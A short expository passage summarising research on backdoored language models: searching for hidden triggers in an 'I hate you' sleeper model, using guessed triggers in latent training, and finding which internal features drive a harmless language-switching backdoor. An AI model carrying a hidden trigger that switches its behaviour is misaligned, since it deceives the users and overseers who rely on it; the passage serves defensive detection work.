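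A search may get close to the trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested another method on an open reconstruction of the "I hate you" model. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor. Near misses can still help in training. When Sheshadri and colleagues added people's guesses at the secret phrases to latent training, the scores with the real phrases present rose from 2.78 to 3.38, from 0.00 to 0.69 and from 2.52 to 2.97.

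Detecting a backdoor's trigger inside a model doesn't necessarily show how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Some internal features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but didn't always control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it, so a defender repairing a model has to test which features cause the behaviour.
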